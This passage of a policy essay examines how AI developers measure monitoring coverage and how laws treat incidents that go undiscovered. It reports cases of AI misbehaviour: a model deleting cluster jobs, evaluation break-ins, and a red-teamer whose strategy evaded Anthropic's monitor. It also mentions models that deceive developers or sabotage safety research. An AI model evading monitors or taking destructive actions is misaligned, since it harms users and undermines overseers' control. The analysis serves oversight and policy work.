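A privacy promise can have exceptions. US law requires OpenAI to report suspected child abuse images even when the customer has zero data retention (ZDR), and customers still use the service. A developer could make similar narrow exceptions for other grave harms, but reviewers would see more innocent text, because software is much less reliable at recognising a plan for a cyberattack than at matching a known image.

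The protections also depend on who the customer is. The Next Web notes that ZDR has never covered OpenAI's consumer plans, and EFS is also for organisations. A hospital can keep a patient's notes from a developer's reviewers, but the patient cannot get the same terms when describing the illness to a consumer chatbot. Hospitals owe duties to third parties that private users do not, but the difference in terms also reflects bargaining power. A developer that offers privacy only to large customers is therefore probably motivated by sales as well as principle.

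Readers can most easily check whether a developer discloses what it cannot see. Confidentiality may be an excellent reason not to read a hospital's conversations, but it does not justify counting them as safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been open about the kind of gap they have. OpenAI acknowledges that its older safety systems for ZDR customers judge each interaction separately, and Anthropic has published the terms of its temporary offer. Neither company's announcement gives the share of traffic that these arrangements cover. Each could publish that share without revealing the contents of any conversation, and readers would then know how much of the traffic an incident count leaves out.

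## How can a safety case separate safety from missing measurement?

Suppose the developer in the invented case publishes a one-step safety case. The developer counted 25 incidents in a month of a million conversations, which is below the promised limit of 30, so it concludes that the assistant is acceptably safe. Both numbers are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer with a dangerous assistant and very few reviewers could make the same argument.

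### Rebuilding the argument

To repair the argument, the developer needs to add claims that it observes the channels where fraud could happen, that its monitoring catches a known share of the fraud it examines, and that flags reach people who act on them. It also needs to claim that none of this got worse during the period. Otherwise, the count may have fallen only because monitoring declined.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a fact that would undermine a claim. The developer will find defeaters harder to explain away if it lists them before the results arrive.

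| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer observes the relevant channels | Use of each channel according to billing records, set against the amounts logged and examined | A channel with heavy use and no logs, or with far fewer flags than its use would predict |
| Monitoring catches a known share of what it examines | Seeded tests, and people reading a random sample of unflagged conversations | A real incident that the monitor read and passed as harmless |
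| Flags reach people who act | Dated records that follow each flag to a decision | Filters that discard real cases, a growing backlog, or a warning that nobody escalated |
| None of this worsened during the period | A dated list of changes to thresholds, filters, retention and staffing, with tests repeated after each | A change that nobody tested, or an unexplained fall in coverage |

Anthropic's contractor gap would have defeated the claim about channels. In OpenAI's failure in May, a team saw the agents' messages but nobody escalated the matter, which would have defeated the claim about flags.

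If all four claims hold, the developer can divide its count by coverage and sensitivity, allow for chance, and compare the result with the limit. If any claim fails, the developer loses its grounds for calling the assistant safe, though this doesn't show that the assistant is dangerous. The developer must then find new evidence or withdraw the conclusion.

In its August risk report, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that its threat modelling is sufficient. None of the eight headings concerns how much of its models' use the company observes, and the detailed description of its monitoring is in an appendix. A separate claim about monitoring coverage would let readers see which conclusions depend on it.

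### Indicators about the monitoring

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires companies to keep testing a safety case against data from real use. Ratiu and colleagues explain that the standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as an unexpected fail-safe activation that may be an early sign of a crash. It does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. An incident count is a lagging indicator, while a fall in coverage is closer to a leading one because it means errors in the safety case may soon go undetected.

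Under the definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, a coverage figure needs a threshold and a related claim to count as a safety performance indicator. For example, "We examined 10% of API traffic" becomes an indicator when the developer adds that it will stop claiming to know the API's fraud rate if coverage falls below 8%.

The developer should report coverage separately for each channel and say what it is counting. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors samples 25% of the exchanges in which its most common agent software takes an action. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, that sample covers the majority of the software's prompts, because most tasks involve many actions. For August, ai.rud.is reports that this monitor reads roughly half of agent text. These figures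 can all be accurate, so a developer could appear to double its coverage by switching from one to another, without monitoring anything more.

Time to detection is the delay between an incident and the developer's discovery of it. For Anthropic's evaluation break-ins, the Office of Rep. Casar put the longest known delay at roughly three months. A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the January break-in, which raised it to seven months. Average delays are nearly always too low because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. The developer should also compare the delay with how long it keeps its logs. If a developer typically takes 90 days to discover a fraud but deletes logs after 30, the relevant logs will usually be gone by the time it investigates.

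A review backlog shows whether people can keep up with the software. Suppose a classifier sends reviewers 100 flags a week and they can judge 80. After ten weeks, 200 flags are waiting, and a serious case could sit among them for more than two weeks. Ratiu and colleagues propose an alarm that goes off when new violations of an indicator arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones. They call such alarms meta-SPIs, which are safety performance indicators that track how other safety performance indicators are used.

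Anthropic met a similar problem in training. By spring 2026, its monitors were flagging flawed training tasks that a person had to judge one by one, and flaws began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. A developer can also clear a backlog by raising the threshold for a flag, so it should publish the threshold's history along with the size of the backlog.

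Another of Ratiu and colleagues' alarms goes off when a loss occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator. An AI developer could track the share of its confirmed incidents that outsiders reported first. If customers and journalists were first to report 12 of last quarter's 20 incidents, the monitors had found only eight. A low share would be much less informative than a high one, because the victims of a fake invoice seldom know that a model wrote it.

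The share of traffic that the developer does not log at all should also have its own indicator. That share can grow without any decision about monitoring if large customers move to a partner's cloud or sign up for zero data retention. Billing records would show the change within a month.

### Seeded tests

To measure sensitivity, a developer needs cases it already knows are harmful. In a seeded test, it puts these cases into the live stream without marking them and records how far each one gets through the monitoring process. The classifier might miss a planted fraud, a later filter might drop it, or a tired reviewer might close it as harmless. The developer knows when it planted each case, so the test also measures time to detection.

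Anthropic ran a small test of this kind before April. Staff took five transcripts from an internal exercise in which people had imitated a misbehaving model, and inserted them into a day's traffic. The test covered the second stage of one monitoring pipeline. This stage discards 95% of what the monitor flags and summarises the rest for researchers. Four of the five transcripts reached the researchers.

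Four successes out of five planted cases give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to over 99% for the true rate, which is too wide to settle much. The developer would need about 250 planted cases to measure a rate near 80% to within five percentage points. Anthropic had not run a similar test on the filters for its other monitor, and it regularly changed those filters without checking how many real cases the new versions lost. Under the rebuilt argument, someone would have to repeat the test after each of those changes before the developer could again claim that monitoring had not worsened.

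The main weakness of seeded tests is that planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. People who write a fake fraud case tend to make it look like fraud, and a model asked to act maliciously may announce its intentions. Anthropic's results for two versions of one monitor suggest how this could mislead a developer. The newer version, which reasons before it answers, caught 100% of synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, up from 92%. But of seven internal transcripts that Anthropic had picked out for recklessness or security risk, the newer version caught five and the older version caught six. A difference of one case could easily be chance, but a developer that looked only at the synthetic score would have recorded a clear improvement.

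Real incidents also revealed a fault in the filters. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage of filtering did not pass them to researchers. Anthropic thinks this is probably because that stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. The five planted transcripts could have shown how the stage treats destructive accidents only if at least one transcript had contained such an accident.

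Sensitivity also depends heavily on who is trying to avoid detection. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitor on Anthropic's behalf. The newer version largely withstood about three-quarters of the employee's handmade strategies, but caught almost none of the attempts that used the best one. Anthropic considers it unlikely that Mythos Preview would find and competently exploit such weaknesses without being told about them. If so, an average detection rate may be a fair guide to how well the monitor catches the model's ordinary misbehaviour, but a poor guide to how well it catches an informed attacker. A safety case should therefore report separate detection rates for each.

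A developer can make its planted cases more realistic by basing them on past incidents, with names and details changed, and by asking people outside the monitoring team to write them. It should keep some cases back so that engineers cannot tune the monitor to them. It can also have people read conversations that the monitor classified as harmless. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts for their training and test data and saw few important misses. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by random sampling or other methods that did not rely on a model's scores. Random reading works well for common harms, but planted cases are the only practical test for a harm that occurs five times in a million conversations.

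### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the 2026 winter fellowship at the research organisation GovAI, examines whether outsiders can judge this kind of evidence. It covers the agents that developers use for their own work and the danger that a misaligned model might, for example, sabotage safety research. Its authors knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their offline monitoring of such agents.

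They concluded that neither had published enough. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. The difference can be large. Suppose a developer examines 25% of its traffic, its monitor flags 95% of the attacks in that portion, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of the attacks they see. Only about 17% of all attacks would lead to any action, yet the developer could still truthfully report a detection rate of 95%.

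OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only blatant misbehaviour. The comparison would be more useful if the employees had read a random sample, because they would have had some chance of finding subtle cases. OpenAI would also need to say how many transcripts the employees flagged. If they flagged 20, for instance, the monitor could still be missing up to 14% of similar cases.

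GovAI makes five recommendations. The table compares them with what Anthropic had published about its monitoring by April 2026.

| GovAI's recommendation | Anthropic in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Published for most staff use |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Four of five, in a test of one monitor's filters |
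| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | No figure |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | No figure |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Mixed, with some human-made attacks and a few real transcripts |

Anthropic's five-transcript test is a very small, partial exception to GovAI's criticism. The company acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour. It expected them to catch blatant cases but perhaps not subtle ones.

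The recommendations would also suit monitoring of customers' use, with one addition. GovAI asks companies to report the share of outputs they monitor. A developer with many business customers should also report how much of the unmonitored output it has kept and could still examine later.

### Rules for changes in coverage

Indicators are of little use if the developer can decide what they mean after seeing them. Ratiu and colleagues credit Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) with the term "dynamic safety case", which describes a safety case that changes with the evidence. They add that this early work did not explain how to define the monitors or how to respond when one finds a violation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists when and how to update a safety case after deployment among the questions that still need research. Four rules would address the part of the problem that concerns missing measurement.

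The developer should show its incident counts beside its coverage. Suppose another, much larger developer has also promised fewer than 30 incidents per million conversations. In one quarter, it finds 110 incidents in 100 million conversations, and it could report a rate of 1.1 per million in a press release.

| Channel | Conversations | Share examined | Sensitivity | Incidents found | Estimated incidents |
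|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 50 million | 10% | 80% | 80 | 1,000 |
| API | 30 million | 5% | 60% | 30 | 1,000 |
| Unlogged traffic | 20 million | 0% | Unknown | 0 | Unknown |

The estimates total 2,000 incidents in the 80 million logged conversations, or 25 per million, before allowing for chance. That is within the promised limit of 30 per million, but more than 20 times the rate in the press release.

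A safety case should also assume the worse incident rate for unlogged conversations until the developer has evidence for a better one. If the developer assumes that these conversations resemble the logged ones, it keeps its promise. If it assumes that they are twice as risky as API conversations, the total rises to 3,333 incidents, or 33 per million, and it breaks the promise. The result changes at 50 incidents per million unlogged conversations. Evidence for a lower rate could come from customers who agree to a random check. About 60,000 conversations with no incidents would be enough, if the reviewers missed nothing.

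A developer that can't get such evidence can still be honest by narrowing its claim. It could say that the assistant meets the limit in the consumer app and the API, but that it doesn't know whether the assistant does so elsewhere. A hospital choosing an unlogged service would then know that the safety case doesn't cover that service.

The developer should reopen the safety case whenever coverage falls by more than an agreed amount. UL 4600 similarly requires companies to consider whether a software update also calls for new safety indicators. For an AI developer, the trigger might be a 10% fall in any channel's coverage, a new filter, or a shorter retention window. The developer should also reopen the case when it moves customers to a system like Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, even if monitoring improves, because incidents that the developer used to count would now go to the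 customer.

Reopening the safety case need not take long. A developer replacing a classifier can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a few weeks. Suppose the old one finds 40 incidents and the new one finds 60, including all of the original 40. A 50% rise in the count after the switch would then be expected even if incidents were no more frequent, and an unchanged count would suggest that incidents had fallen by a third.

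Finally, the developer should set its coverage before it sees any results. Suppose reviewers plan to read 10,000 conversations, and the developer meets its target if they find fewer than 16 incidents. Suppose also that the assistant is somewhat too dangerous, so a sample of that size would contain 20 incidents on average. The developer would still pass by luck about 16% of the time. Now suppose a manager may end the review after 5,000 conversations if fewer than eight incidents have turned up. The chance of passing rises to 27%, although nobody has falsified anything and the manager may sincerely believe that reading the rest would waste money.

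This rule should not stop a developer from searching further when it finds something alarming. The developer can report the planned sample as its indicator and list any extra searches separately. Otherwise, a team that followed up a suspicious account and found 30 more incidents would be penalized for its effort, much like the hospitals that scanned more.

### Cost, empty targets and attackers

Developers who cannot afford to examine everything can still make a safety case, provided that they know their coverage and it is large enough for the claim. A developer that examines a random 2% of its traffic can support a modest claim about common harms. A claim about rare and severe harms requires more evidence, and a developer unwilling to pay for that evidence should not make the claim.

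Anthropic's April update also argues that partial monitoring of a misaligned model might be enough because a model that attempts sabotage at all will probably try more than once. If a model has many opportunities and acts on each with the same small probability, its chance of acting exactly once is at most about 37%. Repeated attempts make detection more likely when monitoring is already fairly good. A pipeline that catches half of all attempts has a 75% chance of catching at least one of two. If it catches only 0.2% of them, a second attempt raises that chance to just 0.4%, so the argument provides little reassurance about Anthropic's most thinly sampled traffic.

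A more serious objection is that a developer can raise coverage without improving its monitoring. It could run a nearly useless classifier over every conversation and claim to monitor 100% of its traffic. It could also focus on the conversations that are easiest to review. Suppose short chats make up 90% of its traffic and long agent tasks the other 10%, and it examines half of each. If it raises coverage of the chats to 95% and cuts coverage of the agent tasks to 5%, total coverage rises from 50% to 86%, even though it now examines very few of the tasks that could do the most damage.

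Seeded tests would expose the first trick, and reporting by channel would expose the second. But developers can game any indicator, and they can game seeded tests by planting easy cases or tuning the monitor to recognise them. The best protection is probably to have the planted cases chosen by someone whose pay does not depend on the result, and to compare the scores regularly with incidents discovered in other ways. If a monitor catches 98% of planted frauds but missed four of the last six real ones, the developer should judge it by its record on the real ones.

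The remaining objection is that publishing a gap helps attackers. Anthropic admits that its safeguards against misaligned models "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity". It withheld the details of known weaknesses in its monitoring, partly to keep them out of the training data of future models, which are themselves possible attackers.

That is a good reason to withhold a method of evading a monitor, but a much weaker reason to withhold how much traffic it covers. A fraudster who learns that a developer examines 5% of API conversations still can't tell which 5%. Learning that one channel keeps no logs would help him more, but developers and cloud companies already publish their retention terms. Anthropic has twice published its sampling rates for staff use while redacting the specific weaknesses, so a developer can disclose its coverage without revealing how to evade the monitor.

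Developers can share the sensitive part with outsiders in confidence. A framework listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, sets out what companies should disclose about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models they use internally. It also covers ways to reduce the risks of disclosure, and is meant for private reports to regulators as well as public documents. Anthropic said in April that it would show some external reviewers its redacted text and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

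The value of such a review depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for METR. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a developer's own report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its claims, but they cannot check whether a monitor really reads 25% of the traffic. They would need the logs, the billing records and permission to plant some test cases of their own to check that.

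## What can regulators do about a developer that does not look?

METR's reviewers had to work from Anthropic's own report, but a regulator can demand logs and billing records if a law gives it that power and the developer has kept them. Most current AI laws require developers to report serious incidents they know about, but few clearly require them to look for incidents.

### State laws and the moment of discovery

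A knowledge trigger is a legal duty that begins only when a company knows, or should know, of a problem. Suppose a reviewer reads a worrying conversation about poisons on Monday, sees a news report of a similar death on Wednesday and confirms the connection on Friday. A reporting deadline that runs from a reasonable belief could start on Wednesday, and one that runs from a confirmed finding would start on Friday, but neither would start if the developer had no reviewers.

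California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an incident can qualify even if nobody was hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that barely monitors its models is unlikely to discover this kind of deception.

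New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and borrows California's definition, but allows only 72 hours to report. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident or of "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the final deal that December described 72 hours from "determining" that an incident occurred. The first wording makes it harder to delay reporting by leaving a suspicion unresolved, but under both wordings the period begins only after the developer learns something.

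SB 53 also creates an indirect duty to monitor. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. If a developer promises in its framework to scan all API traffic and then stops, it breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. But because developers write their own frameworks, they can reduce their legal risk by making vague promises.

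Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 and can take place even if the developer has found nothing to report.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires developers to monitor deployed systems, but mainly "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Article 72 requires the company that puts such a system on the market to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, and the Act sets no minimum share of uses to examine.

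The Act's logging rules should supply some of that data. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. The provider of a hiring tool might therefore record that the tool ranked 200 applicants at ten o'clock and argue that the rules don't require a record of why.

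Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most API traffic for only 30 days. But the six-month minimum covers only the logs under each company's control, and data protection law can shorten it.

The reporting duty still depends on knowledge. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or was reasonably likely to have done so. The final deadline is 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware" of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the deadline can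 run from when the deployer becomes aware, a provider cannot always delay it by leaving monitoring to its customers. Deployers must immediately pass on incidents they "have identified", so a deployer that does little monitoring will have few incidents to report.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the logging and deployer rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so those two articles probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, a system of a type already on the market will generally stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The regulation also replaced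 a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

A general chat assistant is usually not a high-risk system, but the model behind it may be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay. A provider could read "keep track of" as a duty to search for incidents, or only as a duty to list the ones it hears about.

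The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers providers one way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release, and the code mentions privacy-preserving logging as one possible method. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must also check media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies clear ways to report incidents. These duties require developers to look, but mostly outside their own logs, so a signatory could follow the news closely and still miss nearly all the fraud on its service.

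The code gives developers between two and 15 days to report an incident, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the deadlines are counted from when the signatory becomes aware of the incident, and that the duty to report covers harm a model is "reasonably suspected" to have caused. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

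The Commission seems aware that a duty to report is weak without records. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers it essential for providers to track relevant information before an incident, because the warning signs are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of it.

Under the 2026 regulation, there is one kind of harm for which a provider cannot defend itself by showing that it never checked what its image generator produced. From 2 December 2026, the regulation prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals, the ban covers a system not designed for this if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, which can include abuse detection.

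### One unlogged harm under each law

Suppose that in early 2027 a model gives a user expert help in making a toxic gas, and he releases it in a shopping centre, seriously injuring 60 people. He reaches the model through a business customer with zero data retention. The developer's real-time classifier misses the conversation, nobody stores it, and the police never learn where he got his instructions. Assume the developer and its model are large enough to fall under every law, the developer has signed the EU code, and each law applies to the attack.

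The attack counts as a critical safety incident in California, where the definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with a chemical weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It also counts as a serious incident in the EU, where serious harm to one person's health is enough.

| Law | Does the developer break a duty to report? | Could its failure to look break the law? |
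|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, because it never discovered the incident | Only if its framework promised to monitor this route |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, under either description of the trigger | Probably only if it departed from its published framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably not, if the trigger resembles California's | Possibly, and an audit from 2028 might expose the gap |
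| EU rules for high-risk systems | No, because a general assistant is not high-risk | No |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | No, because it never became aware | Possibly, if its monitoring as a whole was inadequate |

The developer probably breaks no reporting duty anywhere, and its position would be worse if it had looked. If a reviewer had read the conversation and wrongly closed it as a chemistry student's question, a prosecutor could argue that the developer had discovered the incident or had the facts.

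The result would be different for a high-risk system. Suppose the same developer launches a hiring tool in the EU in 2028 that rejects older applicants and cannot record events. The developer would break the logging rule even if nobody noticed the discrimination. If the tool kept logs but the developer never analysed any performance data, the developer would break the monitoring rule. A regulator could prove either violation without finding a victim.

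### Making developers look

A regulator could set a minimum level of monitoring. This would help most when developers monitor less to save money, because their competitors would have to bear the same cost. The rule could require enough monitoring to have a 95% chance of finding at least one incident if the true rate were, say, 30 per million conversations. If monitoring catches 60% of the incidents in the conversations it examines, a developer would need to examine about 167,000 random conversations. This rule would be better than a fixed percentage because the share of traffic needed depends on the developer's size: 0.17% for a developer with 100 million conversations, and 17% for one with a million.

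Requiring developers to keep conversations for a minimum period would let investigators review them after a complaint. This is the most intrusive of the remedies because it creates a store of private text, almost all of it innocent. A regulator could reduce the intrusion by letting customers hold the records themselves, as they do under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Lawmakers could also count the reporting deadline from when a developer should have known of an incident. That would reduce the advantage of not looking, but the rule is hard to apply without records. In the gas example, a prosecutor would have to show that reasonable monitoring would have caught a conversation that no longer exists. The developer could reply that its classifier had checked the conversation and missed it, as another company's might have. A "should have known" rule therefore works better alongside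 a minimum standard, which a court can use to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

Requiring developers to report their monitoring coverage is much cheaper. A developer would publish its coverage, its test results and the share of use it does not log, all of which a sound safety case needs anyway. This would make a low incident count harder to misread, but reporting alone would not give developers a reason to examine more, because customers may treat an unmeasured product as average, as the earlier pricing example showed.

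Someone also has to check the figures. The 2026 regulation gives the EU's AI Office powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many chat assistants. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal files. They can also require access to a system and order a company to retain data needed to assess compliance. They do not have to open a formal investigation first, and a company that refuses an inspection the office has formally ordered can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. But an order to retain data cannot recover conversations the company never stored, so it is most useful early, such as after a first complaint.

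Employees can reveal why a company stopped looking, which logs do not record. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These rules are less useful when reducing monitoring is legal, because an engineer who learns that her managers halved the review budget to lower the reported incident rate may have no violation to report. She would have one if the law set a minimum level of monitoring, or if the company had published a false coverage figure.

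### When missing records count against a company

Courts sometimes assume that lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) governs this for electronic records. It applies when a party should have preserved information for current or expected litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The judge can presume that the information was unfavourable, or tell a jury that it may do so, only after finding "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation", and even serious carelessness does not meet that standard.

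Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees turned their history on. In the Google Play antitrust litigation, the company left employees to decide which chats to keep, even after its duty to preserve evidence had begun. Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that Google had intended to keep chat evidence out of the case. That December, he told the jury in Epic Games' case that it could infer the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic, but jurors had plenty of other evidence, so nobody can tell how much the instruction mattered.

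Courts that strongly disapprove of missing records may still not impose a separate penalty for them, as two other Google cases show. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google in the US government's search case in August 2024, declined to punish it for the deleted chats because doing so would not have changed his findings on liability. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025, also saw no need for an adverse inference.

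An AI developer would be in a position like Google's if it let its 30-day deletion of conversations continue after a credible threat of a lawsuit over a fraud. It would be much safer if it had shortened its retention window under a general policy before anyone threatened to sue. It would be safer still if it had never recorded the conversations, because Rule 37(e) concerns information that a party has lost. The rule therefore discourages companies from destroying evidence once a lawsuit is threatened, but it may encourage them to avoid creating that evidence in the first place.

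A legislature could close that gap with its own presumption. If a law required a log and the developer did not have it, a regulator could assume the higher of two plausible incident rates until the developer produced a random sample or other evidence. The presumption should cover only records the law required. Otherwise, it would punish a developer for keeping a lawful privacy promise to a hospital.

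### Lower penalties for problems a firm finds itself

A developer may avoid looking because it expects to be penalised for what it finds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to weaken that motive since 1995. Under the current version of its audit policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a company that finds its own violation can avoid the entire punitive part of a civil penalty. It must have found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, and generally has to disclose it within 21 days and correct it within 60. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law.

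The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm. The 21 days begin when any employee has an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that a violation has or may have occurred, so managers cannot postpone the deadline by staying uninformed. The policy also gives no discount for problems found through legally required monitoring. An AI regulator that copied this rule would reward developers for monitoring more than the law requires.

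Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, explain why ordinary fines can fail here. A company decides first whether to investigate and then whether to fix what it finds, and a fine that encourages fixing can discourage investigating. They show that a regulator can get both incentives right by making the fine depend on how hard the company investigated. Since that effort is hard to observe, they consider basing the fine on other things instead, including whether the company disclosed the violation and whether it corrected it.

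Suppose an AI developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its assistant has already caused a harm that carries a $10 million fine. If the developer does not look, the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering any such harm. Looking and making any repairs costs $400,000 on average, and the resulting records raise the regulator's chance to 60%. The developer gets a reduced penalty only if it reports what it finds.

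| Penalty policy | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | $500,000 | $3.4 million |
| Full waiver for reported harm | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| 75% reduction for reported harm | $500,000 | $1.65 million |
| 75% reduction, and inspectors find 40% of unreported harm | $2 million | $1.65 million |

When inspection is weak, only the full waiver persuades the developer to look, but the smaller discount is enough when inspection is stronger. Evidence from the EPA's policy fits this pattern. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

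The evidence on whether such policies uncover important problems is mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported under the audit policy tended to be more minor than those the EPA found itself, and often involved paperwork. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, but these companies may already have been the most willing to improve. An AI regulator could reasonably expect a discount to bring in many reports of minor violations, and should not treat them as proof that developers have searched for serious harm.

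Many US states offered companies a different protection, an audit privilege, which keeps the results of an internal environmental audit out of court. The EPA opposed these privileges, which may encourage audits but also keep the findings from victims and the public. Cybersecurity investigations conducted under legal privilege increasingly produce no final report, which suggests that secrecy can harm learning even inside a company. A reduced penalty is usually better because the company gets it only by telling the regulator what it found.

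### Costs and objections

A monitoring rule could lead to wider surveillance of users. Removing names from stored text only partly addresses this, since Sidhu and colleagues note research showing that attackers can still recover sensitive information from such data. A regulator can limit the harm by requiring developers to keep a random sample rather than everything, and by accepting automated checks on text that stays with the customer. If even that is unacceptable, a developer can still report how much traffic it does not examine.

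Monitoring is a serious burden for small firms because the number of conversations needed to detect a problem that occurs at a given rate barely depends on the developer's size. US state laws largely avoid this by placing their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The 2026 EU regulation lets most small and medium-sized companies follow simpler versions of some of the Act's quality management rules. These exemptions leave gaps, since a small company can sell a dangerous product. Small developers could also reduce the burden by making narrower safety claims or sharing a monitoring service.

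Compulsory reporting could also overwhelm a regulator with trivial incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe a debate over whether developers should report only serious incidents or also minor ones and near misses. Reports of minor incidents take time to read, but some harms, such as fake invoices, look insignificant individually but are serious in total. A regulator could ask for full reports on severe cases and monthly totals for the rest, much as the US road safety regulator does for crashes involving self-driving vehicles.

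The most damaging mistake regulators could make would be to punish the developers that monitor most. If a regulator fined developers for every confirmed incident, one that raised its coverage from 2% to 10% could face five times the fines for the same assistant. It would be better to fine developers for ignoring known dangers, failing to meet the minimum standard or publishing false coverage figures. According to act legal, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice. Developers' lawyers will probably share that doubt until regulators have handled a few reports without treating them as admissions.

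### Matching the remedy to the motive

A developer that has not noticed a gap in its monitoring needs someone to find it. Coverage reports would help if they compared billing records with monitored traffic for every route, and an auditor could catch a broken classifier by planting test cases. Larger fines would do little, because the developer does not know it has anything to fix.

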